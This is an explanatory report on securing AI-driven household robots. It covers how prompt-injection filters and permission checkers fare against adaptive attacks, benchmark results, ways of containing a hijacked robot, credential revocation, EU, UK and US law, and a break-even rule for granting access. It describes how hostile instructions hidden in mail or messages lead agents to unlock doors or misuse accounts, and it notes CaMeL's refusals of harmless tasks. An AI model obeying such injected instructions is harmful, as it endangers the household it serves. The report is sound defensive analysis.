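Many products filter incoming text to block or remove hostile instructions. Filters are easy to add and work well against known attacks. They do much worse under adaptive testing, in which the attacker uses each failure to revise the attack.

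*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, tested a filter called PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent AI model. The filter stopped every fixed attack, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against the filtered model 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks did without the filter. The filter also reduced the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

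*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after testing nine defences against more than 20,000 attacks by an AI that kept trying for hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that worked was ordinary code that checked the model's output, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But these attacks were attempts to extract secrets, and code can find a known secret in outgoing text much more easily than it can judge whether an email about a plumber is honest.

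A filter can still be useful as one of several defenses, but on its own it doesn't limit what the robot can do when an attack gets through.

### Results with and without the defences

Several of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a software agent does banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading material that may contain hostile instructions. Progent's second benchmark, ASB, covers ten other kinds of agent. In another test in the table, commissioned by Anthropic, the firm Trajectory Labs ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex with and without its automatic reviewer.

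| Defence | Tested on | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Software agents (AgentDojo) | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent | Software agents (ASB) | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little change |
| PAuth | Software agents | Not given | 0 of 634 | 100 of 100 with it |
| CaMeL | Software agents | No attacks in this test | No attacks in this test | 49 of 97 with it |
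| Codex's automatic reviewer | Software agent | 19.03% | 5.83% | Not given |
| PIGuard, fixed attacks | Software agents | Under 10% | 0.0% | 89.5% before, 54.4% after |
| RoboGuard | Simulated surroundings | 92.3% | 2.3% | 100% before and after |
| RoboGuard | Wheeled robot | 100% | 0% | 100% before and after |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the tests used different models and attacks. The comparisons within a row are more informative.

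Progent's results are strong for a defence that needs no changes to the model. Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the list. When they instead assumed a careful reviewer who never made a serious mistake, no attacks succeeded. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is easy to fool. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resists attacks better, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 6.8% to 0.5%, a drop of about 93%, so the checker still helps when the model is harder to fool.

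However, the researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that trick the agent into booking a different, legitimate hotel. They argued that even a person couldn't spot this kind of deception and that an attacker who controls the information doesn't need a prompt injection. That is a reasonable way to define Progent's purpose, but the burglar's lie about the plumber is the same kind of attack, so the 1.0% figure doesn't measure how well Progent would protect a family from it.

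PAuth's perfect score comes from its first test, on a benchmark that its own designers built. The hostile commands changed details such as the amount or recipient, used the wrong tool, or skipped a condition. The designers also assumed unambiguous requests, which are easier to translate than much of what people say at home.

A strict design can make a robot less useful. CaMeL completed only 49 of the 97 tasks, although none contained an attack. In 22 cases the planner, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote a program that didn't do the job, and a better model would probably reduce that number. In the other 26, CaMeL refused an action under its security policies. A robot that refused about a quarter of harmless requests would annoy most families, and they might switch the protection off. A maker could have the robot ask an adult instead of refusing, but then the family would have to answer many more questions.

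The Codex figures also come from a competitor of OpenAI, Anthropic, which notes that OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. In the same evaluation, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's own automatic check on. Without the check, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so most of that resistance came from the models themselves.

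Vague requests make attacks easier. In AutoDojo's banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the agent to decide what to do, compared with 13.9% when the request specified everything. People talk to robots in short, vague sentences, and the request about the plumber is typical. A robot that asked the user one question before opening the mailbox would have to infer less about the task from messages written by strangers.

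*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests should also measure wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users. Few of the tests above measure all three. The burden on users matters especially in a home, where nobody is paid to answer the robot's questions.

### Why robots are harder to restrict

Only RoboGuard's results involve a robot. Ravichandran and colleagues tested it on a wheeled Clearpath Jackal with 35 harmful requests, such as finding a person and colliding with them. The requests came from a malicious user, not from text hidden in an email. The robot had no accounts to misuse, and its plans consisted of simple commands such as going to a particular place. In simulation, attackers with full knowledge of RoboGuard succeeded 5.2% of the time, so that knowledge helped them only a little.

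Movement is hard to check because it is continuous. A command to unlock the door is a single named event that Progent can look up in a list, but reaching for the door handle takes many small movements, none of which is forbidden in itself. A refusal from the lock company also does not stop the robot from opening the door by hand.

The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) describes safety checks that run immediately before the robot moves and can work even after every earlier defence has failed. But large AI models may be too slow to supervise fast movements, and an oversensitive monitor will keep stopping the robot unnecessarily. Simple code is fast enough to enforce a distance or speed limit, but it can't distinguish between a robot carrying a parcel and one carrying somebody's jewellery.

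The situation can also change after the check. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes testing robots both on actions that break a rule from the start, such as entering a forbidden zone, and on actions that become unsafe partway through because a person walks into the workspace. A software agent editing a calendar rarely has this problem.

Speech causes a different difficulty, because CaMeL and Progent both start from a trusted request, which in the benchmarks is text typed by one user. In a kitchen, the adult might say, "Let the plumber in at three," while a guest adds, "and leave the door open," and someone talks on television. The robot has to decide which words belong to the request before it can apply any of these designs. If it attributes the guest's words to the adult, CaMeL will pass them to the planner as trusted instructions.

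Physical mistakes are also harder to reverse. An adult can restore a deleted calendar entry but can't take back a pill the parent has swallowed. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a coding agent can work in a sandbox, a closed environment where its errors do no harm, while a robot in a real room has no equivalent. Thea, the robot-control system it describes, therefore takes a fresh sensor reading before the robot moves, limits how far the robot can go and allows only one physical action at a time.

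Even a refusal can be dangerous if it comes at the wrong moment. If a monitor stops the robot just after the robot has turned off the alarm and opened the front door, the house is left open and unprotected. The maker therefore has to give the robot a safe way to finish from each step. For the plumber's visit, the robot would need permission to close and lock the door and rearm the alarm even after the monitor has refused everything else.

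## Containing a compromised robot, and the maker's legal duties

Suppose the limits on the robot's permissions have failed, and a burglar controls the example household's robot. The harm he can do depends on which parts of the robot and the house he can reach from its main computer, and on how quickly the family notices him and cancels the robot's access.

### Stopping the body

An intruder with root access can switch off any limit that the main computer enforces. Laflamme warned that on the G1 this includes collision detection. A safer design puts the limits on speed and force in a small separate controller between the main computer and the motors. The main computer requests a movement, and the controller cuts the power to any motor that moves too fast or pushes too hard. This works only if the main computer can't rewrite the controller's software. The maker could, for example, build the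 controller to accept new software only while somebody holds down a button on the robot.

Even a modest speed limit greatly reduces the energy of a collision, which depends on the square of the speed:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A 41 kg robot, about the weight of a G1, has roughly 20 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second, but only 1.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. But a controller that limits speed and force can't distinguish a helpful movement from a hostile one, so it would let the robot open the front door for a burglar, because that movement is slow and gentle. A very low force limit could also make the robot too weak to help an older parent out of a chair.

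A physical off switch should cut the power directly, because an intruder can make the main computer ignore a request to shut down. A standing humanoid that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the switch, so the separate controller could lower the robot to the floor before the power is cut. The parent and the carer should be able to reach the switch too, since neither has the app. Switching off the robot doesn't cancel its credentials, though, so a burglar who has copied the lock credential can still open the door.

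The family could instead disconnect the robot from the internet. A remote intruder could then no longer send it orders, although malware already on the robot may keep running. Disconnection is practical only if the robot can do useful work without the maker's cloud. Owners of the vulnerable Shark vacuums had good reason to stay online because the vacuums lost so many features without Wi-Fi.

Deciding what the robot should do when it loses its connection is harder. If it stops, a broken router could leave the parent without her pills, or halfway out of a chair with nothing to hold. An attacker could also cause this by jamming the Wi-Fi, without breaking into anything. If the robot carries on, so does any malware on it, and the maker can't send a command to stop it. Hashemi and Hung noted this kind of conflict between security, privacy and safety in home robots, and added that limited computing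 power and energy restrict the security measures a robot can run.

A sensible compromise is to treat a lost connection differently from evidence of a break-in. If the robot loses its connection, it could continue with simple tasks it can do locally. If there is evidence of a break-in, the separate controller could move it to a safe position and stop it. In both cases the parent needs a way to call for help that doesn't depend on the robot, such as an alarm pendant, and a person who can give her the pills.

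### Separating the robot from other devices

Many home routers can create a second network for guests. If the family puts the robot on it, and the router blocks traffic between the two networks, an intruder on the robot can't attack the adults' laptops directly. The separation would also block the UniBLEed route in which someone uses a hacked laptop to get into the robot.

A separate network doesn't stop the robot from misusing its grants. The unlock command can travel over the internet to the lock company's servers and back to the door, just as it does for the plumber. If the robot operates the lock directly over the home network, the family has to allow that connection. A good router can let the robot contact the lock and nothing else, but many families would find this hard to set up, so the maker's app should guide them through it.

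The second network also makes a leaked Wi-Fi password less useful to an attacker, because a password that works only on the robot's network doesn't give access to the laptops.

### Logs and detection

A log of the robot's actions is much more useful if an intruder can't rewrite it. The robot can send each entry immediately to another computer, which accepts new entries but refuses changes to old ones. The maker can also link the entries by giving each one a fingerprint that depends on the fingerprint before it:

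fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H is a hash function, a calculation whose result, the fingerprint, changes completely if a single character of the input changes. Changing Monday's entry therefore changes every later fingerprint. An intruder with root access could recalculate them all, so the robot has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to a place the intruder doesn't control, such as an adult's phone.

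These measures protect old entries, but they can't guarantee that new ones are true. The burglar could open the door and have the robot record that it was charging. But the lock company keeps a separate record. If an unlocking appears only there, either the robot's log is false or someone is using the robot's credential from another computer.

Logs also record the family's private life. The example household's log would show when the parent gets up, how often she takes painkillers and who visits her. The maker can reduce this exposure by recording events without pictures or sound and deleting the records after, say, 30 days. But an intruder may go unnoticed for months, and a 30-day log would then no longer show how he got in.

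A maker can detect some attacks more easily than the family can. For example, SharkNinja could have noticed tokay0's access to other people's vacuums by counting how many devices each certificate was used to listen to.

False alarms limit how strongly the maker can respond to less obvious signs of compromise. If a maker has 100,000 robots and its detector wrongly flags each one once a year on average, it will get about 274 false alarms a day. The maker could reasonably ask 274 owners whether they recognise an action, but automatically stopping 274 robots could leave some people without help they need.

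### Cancelling the robot's access

Revocation means telling a service to stop accepting a credential, and it matters most when someone has copied the credential. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends short-lived tokens and tokens tied to a secret key, which are less useful when copied.

The example family should begin with three physical steps that take seconds: switch off the robot, bolt the front door from the inside, and unplug the indoor cameras. An adult should then cancel the robot's access from a phone or laptop that the burglar is unlikely to control, in this order:

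| Order | What to cancel | Why at this point | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email | It can reset the passwords of the other accounts | Open sessions and rules that forward messages |
| 2 | Account with the robot's maker | It can control the robot and add users, and the maker may store the other tokens | Unfamiliar users, and whether the maker has cancelled the robot's certificate |
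| 3 | Door lock and alarm | Somebody could enter once the family unbolts the door | New entry codes |
| 4 | Medicine dispenser | Nobody can undo a dose that the parent has swallowed | The number of pills left and any changed settings |
| 5 | Indoor cameras | The burglar could watch again once they are plugged in | Other people with access to the pictures |
| 6 | Shopping account | The card company can often reverse a payment | Orders on the way and new delivery addresses |
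| 7 | Calendar | It reveals when the family will be out | Unfamiliar invitations |
| 8 | Heating | Misuse is usually the easiest to notice and correct | The temperature schedule |

For each account, the adult should remove the robot's grant, change the password and sign out every device. Changing the password alone may not be enough, as Swenson found with his Ecovacs vacuum. Some services keep accepting an access token until it expires, even after the owner removes the grant.

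Email comes first because the burglar could otherwise use it to reset the passwords of accounts the family had already secured. If each of the nine accounts takes five minutes and the family leaves email until last, the burglar has up to 40 minutes to do this. The order can change in an emergency. For example, if the parent is alone and about to take a dose, somebody should phone her before doing anything else.

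A button that disconnected every service at once would be much better than a 45-minute checklist. Companies already have something similar. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, lists a standard called SCIM that could create, update and revoke an AI agent's identity across many systems. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) records that firms including Okta and Cloudflare called for "machine-speed revocation" in their responses to NIST. A family has no central directory like a company's. The robot's maker could provide the button, but if the burglar controlled the maker's cloud, the family would still have to check each service.

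This sequence is meant for stolen credentials or a hijacked robot. If the AI model followed an instruction hidden in a message, nobody may have copied a credential, and the family's first job is to find and delete the message before the robot reads it again. If the attacker is the adult who administers the robot, the rest of the family may be unable to carry out the sequence, because that person controls the accounts.

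### Updates and resale

Software updates can repair a whole fleet, but an attacker can also use them to take it over. To prevent tampering, the maker signs each update with a private key, and the robot checks the signature with the matching public key before installing anything. The robot should also refuse to install older versions with known flaws, since their signatures are valid too.

A signature doesn't help if an attacker steals the private key or a dishonest employee misuses it, because every robot will then accept the hostile update as genuine. The maker can reduce this risk by keeping the key offline and requiring two employees to approve each release. It can also send each update to a few robots first. In a fleet of 100,000, a 1% trial would limit a bad update to 1,000 robots if somebody noticed the problem before the rest received it. But when an update fixes a serious flaw, a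 slow release leaves the other 99,000 vulnerable for longer. The separate controller should keep its speed and force limits whatever the update contains.

Updates also end at some point. Only about half of the robot flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database have a confirmed fix, and after support ends, the owner can't expect fixes for new flaws. A robot that works locally can continue offline, but one that depends on the cloud may stop working if the maker shuts down its servers.

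Selling a robot creates a different risk. *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, describes tests of a small home robot with a camera. Modux, a security lab working with Which?, found that a factory reset left the owner's Wi-Fi password on the robot. A buyer who recovered the password and knew where the seller lived could have joined the seller's home network.

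Modux also found that every Ebo Air had the same default administrator password. Someone already on the home Wi-Fi could use it to watch through the camera, record video, speak through the robot and move it, without any sign to the owner. Modux thought access over the internet was possible but didn't achieve it. Enabot fixed both problems. It removed the vulnerable remote-login service, which the robot had never used, so owners lost no features.

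The example household's robot stores a Wi-Fi password, maps, voice profiles and perhaps service tokens. The maker can encrypt all of this with one key held in a security chip, so that destroying the key quickly erases the data. Before selling the robot, the family should also cancel its eight grants, as they would when returning a rented one, and remove it from the app. Otherwise, they might still be able to watch the new owners.

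### European law

The broadest security law for household robots is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which applies to connected hardware and software sold in the EU. It also covers the parts of the maker's cloud that the product needs in order to work, such as the servers that let an owner control it remotely, but not cloud services developed outside the maker's responsibility.

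Part of the act has applied since 11 September 2026. Makers must now report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, a page from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller report within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users, and national authorities may do so if a maker is too slow. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get Ready* that companies previously shared such information mainly by choice.

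The reporting duty has a large gap. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. UniPwn would not have triggered the duty when its discoverers published it, because nobody had observed an attack. The hijacking of Ecovacs vacuums probably would have triggered it if the duty had applied in 2024.

The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. The EU has amended the act since 2024, but NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which the Irish cybersecurity centre updated on the day reporting began, still gives December 2027 for the product rules. Those rules cover some containment measures and leave others out:

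| Measure | Duty from December 2027 | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Local operation | Protect essential and basic functions, including after an incident | The act doesn't specify which of a robot's functions are essential |
| Logs | Record access to data, services and functions, and changes to them, with an opt-out for the user | An abusive administrator could switch the log off |
| Signed updates | Distribute updates securely | A thief with the maker's key can still sign one |
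| Automatic updates | Install security updates by default where applicable, with an opt-out, and supply them free | Updates stop when the support period ends |
| Erasure | Let users permanently remove all data and settings | Other companies may still accept the robot's tokens |
| Separate force controller, off switch or home network | No specific duty | The maker decides, based on its risk assessment |

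The support period must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time, and the maker must state when it ends. Five years may not be enough for a $20,000 robot. Robot start-ups may also go out of business, and the act requires an importer who learns that a maker has closed to tell the authorities and, as far as possible, the users.

A robot sold before 11 December 2027 generally doesn't have to meet the new design rules, however long it stays in use, unless somebody substantially modifies it. The reporting duty applies to older products too. Since August 2025, separate EU rules for radio equipment have also required many internet-connected devices to protect personal data, so makers still have security duties for robots sold in December 2026.

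The European Union classifies smart locks, security cameras and alarm systems as "important" products, which face stricter checks before sale. It also lists general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes, but it doesn't mention household robots. If a robot doesn't fit one of the listed categories, its maker can do the checks and declare that the robot complies, so the example household's robot could face a less strict assessment than the door lock it opens.

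The EU Machinery Regulation is more relevant to the robot's movements. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, it applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that it covers software, autonomous systems, cybersecurity and AI, including systems that detect people or prevent collisions. IBF Solutions, which advises makers on product safety, considers two of its requirements especially relevant, protection against tampering and safe, reliable control systems. IBF also reports that industry asked to delay both until December 2027 because the technical standard was late.

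The regulation's benefit to families is uncertain. It excludes household appliances already covered by the EU's electrical or radio rules, probably including vacuum cleaners with Wi-Fi. A humanoid that folds laundry might count as a household appliance too, although that seems a poor description of a machine that can lift things and open doors.

In July 2026, the EU also changed how its AI Act applies to machinery. The guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the machinery rules. They moved machinery to a part of the Act that leaves most requirements to machinery law. The safety requirements for the AI in a robot covered by the Machinery Regulation will therefore come mainly from that regulation.

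### Rules in Britain and the United States

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to consumer connected products since 29 April 2024. It bans default passwords that many devices share, and requires makers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. Which? supported the bill but wanted more, including minimum update periods, responsibility for online marketplaces, and a right to a refund or replacement for an insecure device. The password rule addresses the main weakness in the Ebo Air, but none of the three duties requires a factory reset to erase the Wi-Fi password.

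The United States chose a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, for consumer wireless products. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up the programme in March 2024. The original lead administrator, UL Solutions, later withdrew, as the FCC (2026) confirmed in January. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) announced a replacement on 13 April.

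The label still wasn't available in August. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026) explains that organisations with conditional approval can't authorise its use until they are accredited against programme requirements, which the regulator had yet to issue. An American family therefore can't rely on the label when choosing a robot, and a maker doesn't have to apply for it.

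NIST's guidance on AI agents addresses many of the right problems, but it is not law. In their February draft, Booth and colleagues asked how to define least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict, revoke its keys and protect its logs from tampering. They planned to start with companies, where administrators have more control, and said later work might cover individuals' agents. By 17 November, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had posted a summary of comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and was still inviting more.

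Household agents may need different solutions. In its blog post, NIST says that services have little control over a consumer's agent and may mistake it for the consumer, especially if the consumer has given it a password. NIST argues that the secure way to connect an agent must also be the easy way. The adults in the example household will probably choose whichever connection takes the fewest steps.

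### Which duties would catch an over-wide certificate

The Shark certificate is a useful test case for these laws because it belonged to one vacuum but gave access to many others. The table treats each rule as if it had applied to that vacuum.

| Duty | Would it have caught the error? |
|---|---|
| EU reporting duty | No, unless a malicious actor had used it |
| EU access-control duty, from December 2027 | Yes, if the maker or an authority tested access between devices |
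| EU duty to fix vulnerabilities without delay, from December 2027 | Only after somebody found the error |
| EU machinery rules | Probably not, especially if they exclude the vacuum |
| UK ban on shared default passwords | No, because the error was in the certificate's permissions |
| UK duty to publish a security contact | No, but it would have helped the researcher report the error |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | No, because the label is voluntary and was not yet available |
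| NIST's work on AI agents | No, because it imposes no duty |

The EU's access-control duty is the strongest of these because it requires protection against unauthorised access, and the act covers the cloud functions a vacuum needs. The maker must also test its products' security regularly. But a maker that assesses its own products could still leave out the key test of whether one customer's vacuum can control another's.

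The duty to fix flaws without delay would have mattered after tokay0's report, since SharkNinja took 131 days to announce a fix. But "without delay" sets no fixed number of days, so the maker and the authorities could still disagree about how long a repair should take.

These laws are less likely to prohibit access broader than the robot needs if the family approved it. If the adults allow the robot to unlock the door at any hour, its access is authorised, even though it needs only two hours a week. The EU's requirement to process no more personal data than necessary might restrict a robot that reads the whole mailbox to find one email. It would do little to limit the robot's access to the lock, because unlocking a door requires hardly any data.

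## Weighing the benefits of access against the added risk

The law will mostly not restrict grants the family has approved, so the family has to decide how much access to give the robot, and it needs some idea of how useful that access would be. The best evidence comes from smart homes and from robots that help disabled people. Those systems had much less access than the example household's robot, so the results are a better guide to which kinds of help people value than to how much eight grants would add.

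### What access buys

The clearest gains are in independence. Ding, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Mainstream Smart Home Technology–Based Intervention to Enhance Functional Independence*, equipped the homes of 17 people who use powered wheelchairs with ordinary smart-home products, such as voice-controlled locks, lights and blinds. An occupational therapist asked each person which everyday tasks they wanted to manage better. The team worked on 127 of these tasks. In 95 of them (75%), the person went from needing help to needing none, and only 8 tasks showed no change. Locking and unlocking doors was the most common task that involved controlling the home.

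The equipment and its installation cost $3,308 per person on average, or about $590 for each task that a participant could now do alone, not counting the therapist's time. The true benefit may be smaller, because the participants rated their own performance and kept the equipment afterwards, and there was no control group.

A robot might help with some of the tasks that the team couldn't solve. For example, a medicine dispenser didn't help people who couldn't reach the pills and pick them up. The team rejected a smart shower control that overrode the manual one, because a fault could have left someone unable to adjust the water. A family that relies on a robot to open the door faces the same problem when the robot breaks down.

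Robots with arms can already do some of this work, but slowly. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested a wheeled robot for 12 days in the home of a 39-year-old man with quadriplegia. He controlled it with sleeves that detected faint muscle signals in his forearms. He used the robot to drink from a cup, fetch an energy drink from another room, scratch his shoulder and photograph his aquarium. The 11 tasks each took 2 to 12½ minutes, and a researcher stayed nearby to stop the robot if necessary. The man gained independence, although a carer could probably have done most of the tasks faster.

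One small permission can matter a great deal to someone who depends on others. *You have interrupted me again!* describes a care-home resident with multiple sclerosis who could use a voice assistant to turn off the bedroom light without asking a carer. The resident said this was the first personal autonomy they had regained since their diagnosis.

There is less evidence that robots save time than the number of citations suggests. *The use of robotic arms for individuals with severe upper-limb disabilities* (Fortin-Bédard, Atigossou and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the wheelchair-mounted arm JACO could cut caregiving time by 41%, and a finding that the MANUS arm saved 1.2 hours of help a day. *Assistive Robotic Arm to Support Activities of Daily Living* (Fosbrooke, Christen and colleagues, 2026) cites savings of 1.31 and 1.25 hours a day. All four figures come from the same two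 studies, published in 2011 and 2005, and the 41% is the output of an economic model. Fosbrooke and colleagues say that none of the three arms on the market has robust evidence of long-term benefit for people with tetraplegia. They are testing their own arm with up to 15 people for six days each, but had no results when they published their plan in March 2026.

People also don't want a robot for everything. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, some participants said they would try the arm first when they were alone, but might leave urgent tasks to a caregiver. They generally didn't want it for personal care or emotional support.

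Results for older people depend on the type of study. *Smart home technology to support older people's quality of life* (Aggar, Sorwar and colleagues, 2022) reports that average quality of life rose among 60 people aged 68 to 90 over a 12-week smart-home programme. But with no control group, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from the technology. *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life* (Lu, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of sensors that reported people's daily activities to them, their families and their care providers. The analysis covered 130 people with an average age of 82. After six months, the monitored group scored 0.045 higher on a scale of care-related quality of life, about half the 0.08 that the researchers had set as clinically significant. After 12 months the difference was no longer statistically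 significant, though the pandemic may have affected that result. The sensors made no significant difference to depression or to people's ability to manage daily tasks.

Some of the benefit goes to relatives. *Adoption and Use of a Smart Home Connected Care System* (Pemberton, Carter and Mehandjiev, 2026) reports a survey of 91 users of a system that told a relative when an older person moved around the house. In written answers, people often said the system was useful because it gave the relative peace of mind. The paper also reports that usefulness didn't predict whether people intended to use the system, but that finding is hard to trust because the coefficients in the results table don't match the test statistics beside them.

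Help in an emergency is a rarer benefit, but it can be worth much more. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90 for a year. Of the 66 who fell, 20 (30%) lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once. Call alarms were widely available, but people didn't use them in most of the falls that led to such a long wait. A robot that noticed the fall by itself wouldn't depend on anyone pressing a button.

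A robot could plausibly get help to someone faster after a fall, but this is hard to demonstrate. *Fall incidents unraveled* analyses 26 filmed falls by three frail older people. They spent an average of 11 minutes on the ground when someone used a call alarm, and 28 minutes when they were alone and nobody used one. With so few falls, the difference could easily be chance. None of this research tested a robot, which could miss a fall in another room. To be useful after a fall, a robot would need permission to watch the person and to open the door to an ambulance crew at any hour, which looks excessive in a normal week.

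Broad access should also mean fewer interruptions, because the robot has fewer reasons to stop and ask. The closest evidence is about steering a robot rather than approving its actions. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) describes a four-legged assistance robot tested in its operator's home, and reports that the operator's mental load fell as the robot did more by itself.

### The break-even rule

A grant is worth giving if its benefit, after the cost of any safeguards, is greater than the loss it can be expected to add:

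B − C > p × ΔL

B is the yearly benefit of the grant. C is the safeguards' yearly cost to the user, such as time spent answering questions, and p is the yearly chance that a hostile party controls the robot. ΔL is the extra loss that party would cause with this grant, given the other grants the robot already has.

Dividing by ΔL gives the break-even chance:

p* = (B − C) ÷ ΔL

The grant is worth giving if p is below p*.

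ΔL depends on the other grants because access to one service can make access to another more dangerous. Afroze, Tu and Hei (2024), in *Securing the Future*, warn that someone who controls a connected robot may be able to take control of other devices too. In the invented burglary example, control of the lock alone raises the chance of a quiet entry from 1% to 20% (19 percentage points). If the burglar already controls the alarm and can read the calendar, control of the lock raises it from 5% to 100% (95 points). The family should therefore reconsider access to the lock whenever it connects another service.

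### The door lock, with invented figures

Suppose the robot opens the front door 156 times a year and saves one of the adults ten minutes each time. That is 26 hours, worth $390 at $15 an hour. The family is considering three designs:

- **Unlimited access.** The robot can operate the lock and the alarm at any time. There is no safeguard to pay for, but a hostile party would cause an extra loss of $20,000.
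- **Time-limited codes without alarm control.** These take $40 worth of the adults' time a year, which leaves a benefit of $350, and reduce the loss to $4,000.
- **Confirmation of every use.** At half a minute each, 156 confirmations take 78 minutes, worth $19.50, which leaves $370.50. If the adults stop 90% of the loss, $2,000 remains.

The last three columns of the table show the yearly benefit minus the expected loss for different values of p, rounded to the nearest dollar. The final row uses a less optimistic assumption about confirmation.

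| Design | B − C | ΔL | Break-even p* | Net value if p = 0.1% | If p = 1% | If p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | $390 | $20,000 | 1.95% | $370 | $190 | −$610 |
| Time-limited, no alarm | $350 | $4,000 | 8.75% | $346 | $310 | $150 |
| Confirmed, stops 90% of loss | $370.50 | $2,000 | 18.5% | $369 | $351 | $271 |
| Confirmed, stops 13.6% of loss | $370.50 | $17,280 | 2.1% | $353 | $198 | −$494 |

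A high break-even chance doesn't by itself make a design the best choice. If p is 0.1%, unlimited access is slightly better than confirmation, because the confirmations cost more than the loss they prevent. Above about 0.11%, confirmation is better if it prevents 90% of the loss.

The estimated value of confirmation depends mostly on that 90% figure. In the experiment Anthropic commissioned, only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If the adults did no better, confirmation would be worth little more than unlimited access at a p of 1%, and much less than time-limited codes. Confirmation would have to stop about 79% of the loss to match the break-even chance of the time-limited codes.

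The calculation also leaves out emergencies. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that letting in an ambulance crew quickly prevents $10,000 of harm. That would add $200 to the yearly benefit and raise the break-even chance for unlimited access from 1.95% to 2.95%. Time-limited codes would lose that benefit unless they had an exception for emergencies, and requiring confirmation would lose it whenever neither adult answered the phone.

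### Problems with the rule

Nobody has a reliable estimate of p, the probability that an attacker takes over a household robot, because neither the counts of known flaws nor the few known hijackings show how often this happens.

The value of p may also rise with each grant. Connecting email gives strangers a new way to send the robot instructions, and connecting a lock gives burglars a better reason to try. Elsayed (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems*, lists connections to other companies' services among the places where new vulnerabilities can enter. If a grant raises the chance of compromise from p₀ to p₁, and L₀ is the loss a hostile party would already cause through the existing grants, then:

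added expected loss = p₁ × ΔL + (p₁ − p₀) × L₀

The second term is easy to overlook because it concerns services the family connected earlier. Suppose a family is considering connecting email, with a ΔL of $5,000, to a robot whose existing grants put $20,000 at risk. If p stays at 0.5%, the added expected loss is $25 a year. If connecting email raises p to 1.5%, the added expected loss is $75 + $200 = $275 a year, or 11 times as much. These figures are also invented, but they show why a grant that does little damage by itself may still be a bad idea if it raises p.

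It is hard to put a number on injury or surveillance, and just as hard to put one on the benefits. Ring's customers received refunds averaging about $48, but few people would accept that amount to let a stranger watch their bedroom. If B counted only time saved, it would show no gain for the man with quadriplegia who spent several minutes getting himself a drink.

The rule also adds together different people's benefits and losses. One carer quoted in *Digital Assistive Technology Acceptance and Use by Caregivers of Older Adults* was much more at ease because a robot sent an alert if her mother stopped moving for a while. Another family had door locks that notified them if the grandfather tried to go out. The relatives gain reassurance, and the older person gains some safety but loses privacy. In the example household, the adults save 26 hours a year by letting the robot open the door, while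 the parent is more likely to be at home when a burglar exploits that access. If the parent gains nothing from the grant, her own break-even chance is zero.

A p of 1% might describe the risk from criminals who attack whichever robots they can reach, but it doesn't describe the risk from an insider who targets a particular person, such as a husband who has decided to track his wife through the cameras. The chance of misuse is close to 100% in his home and close to zero in many others, so the average doesn't help either kind of household judge its own risk.

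### Deciding without a reliable probability

Break-even values help because the family only has to judge whether p is above or below p*, not know p exactly. Unlimited access to the lock is worth giving if hostile parties take over fewer than about one robot in 51 each year. For time-limited codes, the threshold is about one in 11. A family could reasonably believe the risk is below one in 11 without being sure it is below one in 51.

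A family can set a worst-case limit for harms that people can't or won't price, since break-even values don't work for these. The limit applies however unlikely the harm is. For example, the family could decide that a compromised robot must not be able to release more than one day's medicine or cause a burglary loss of more than $5,000.

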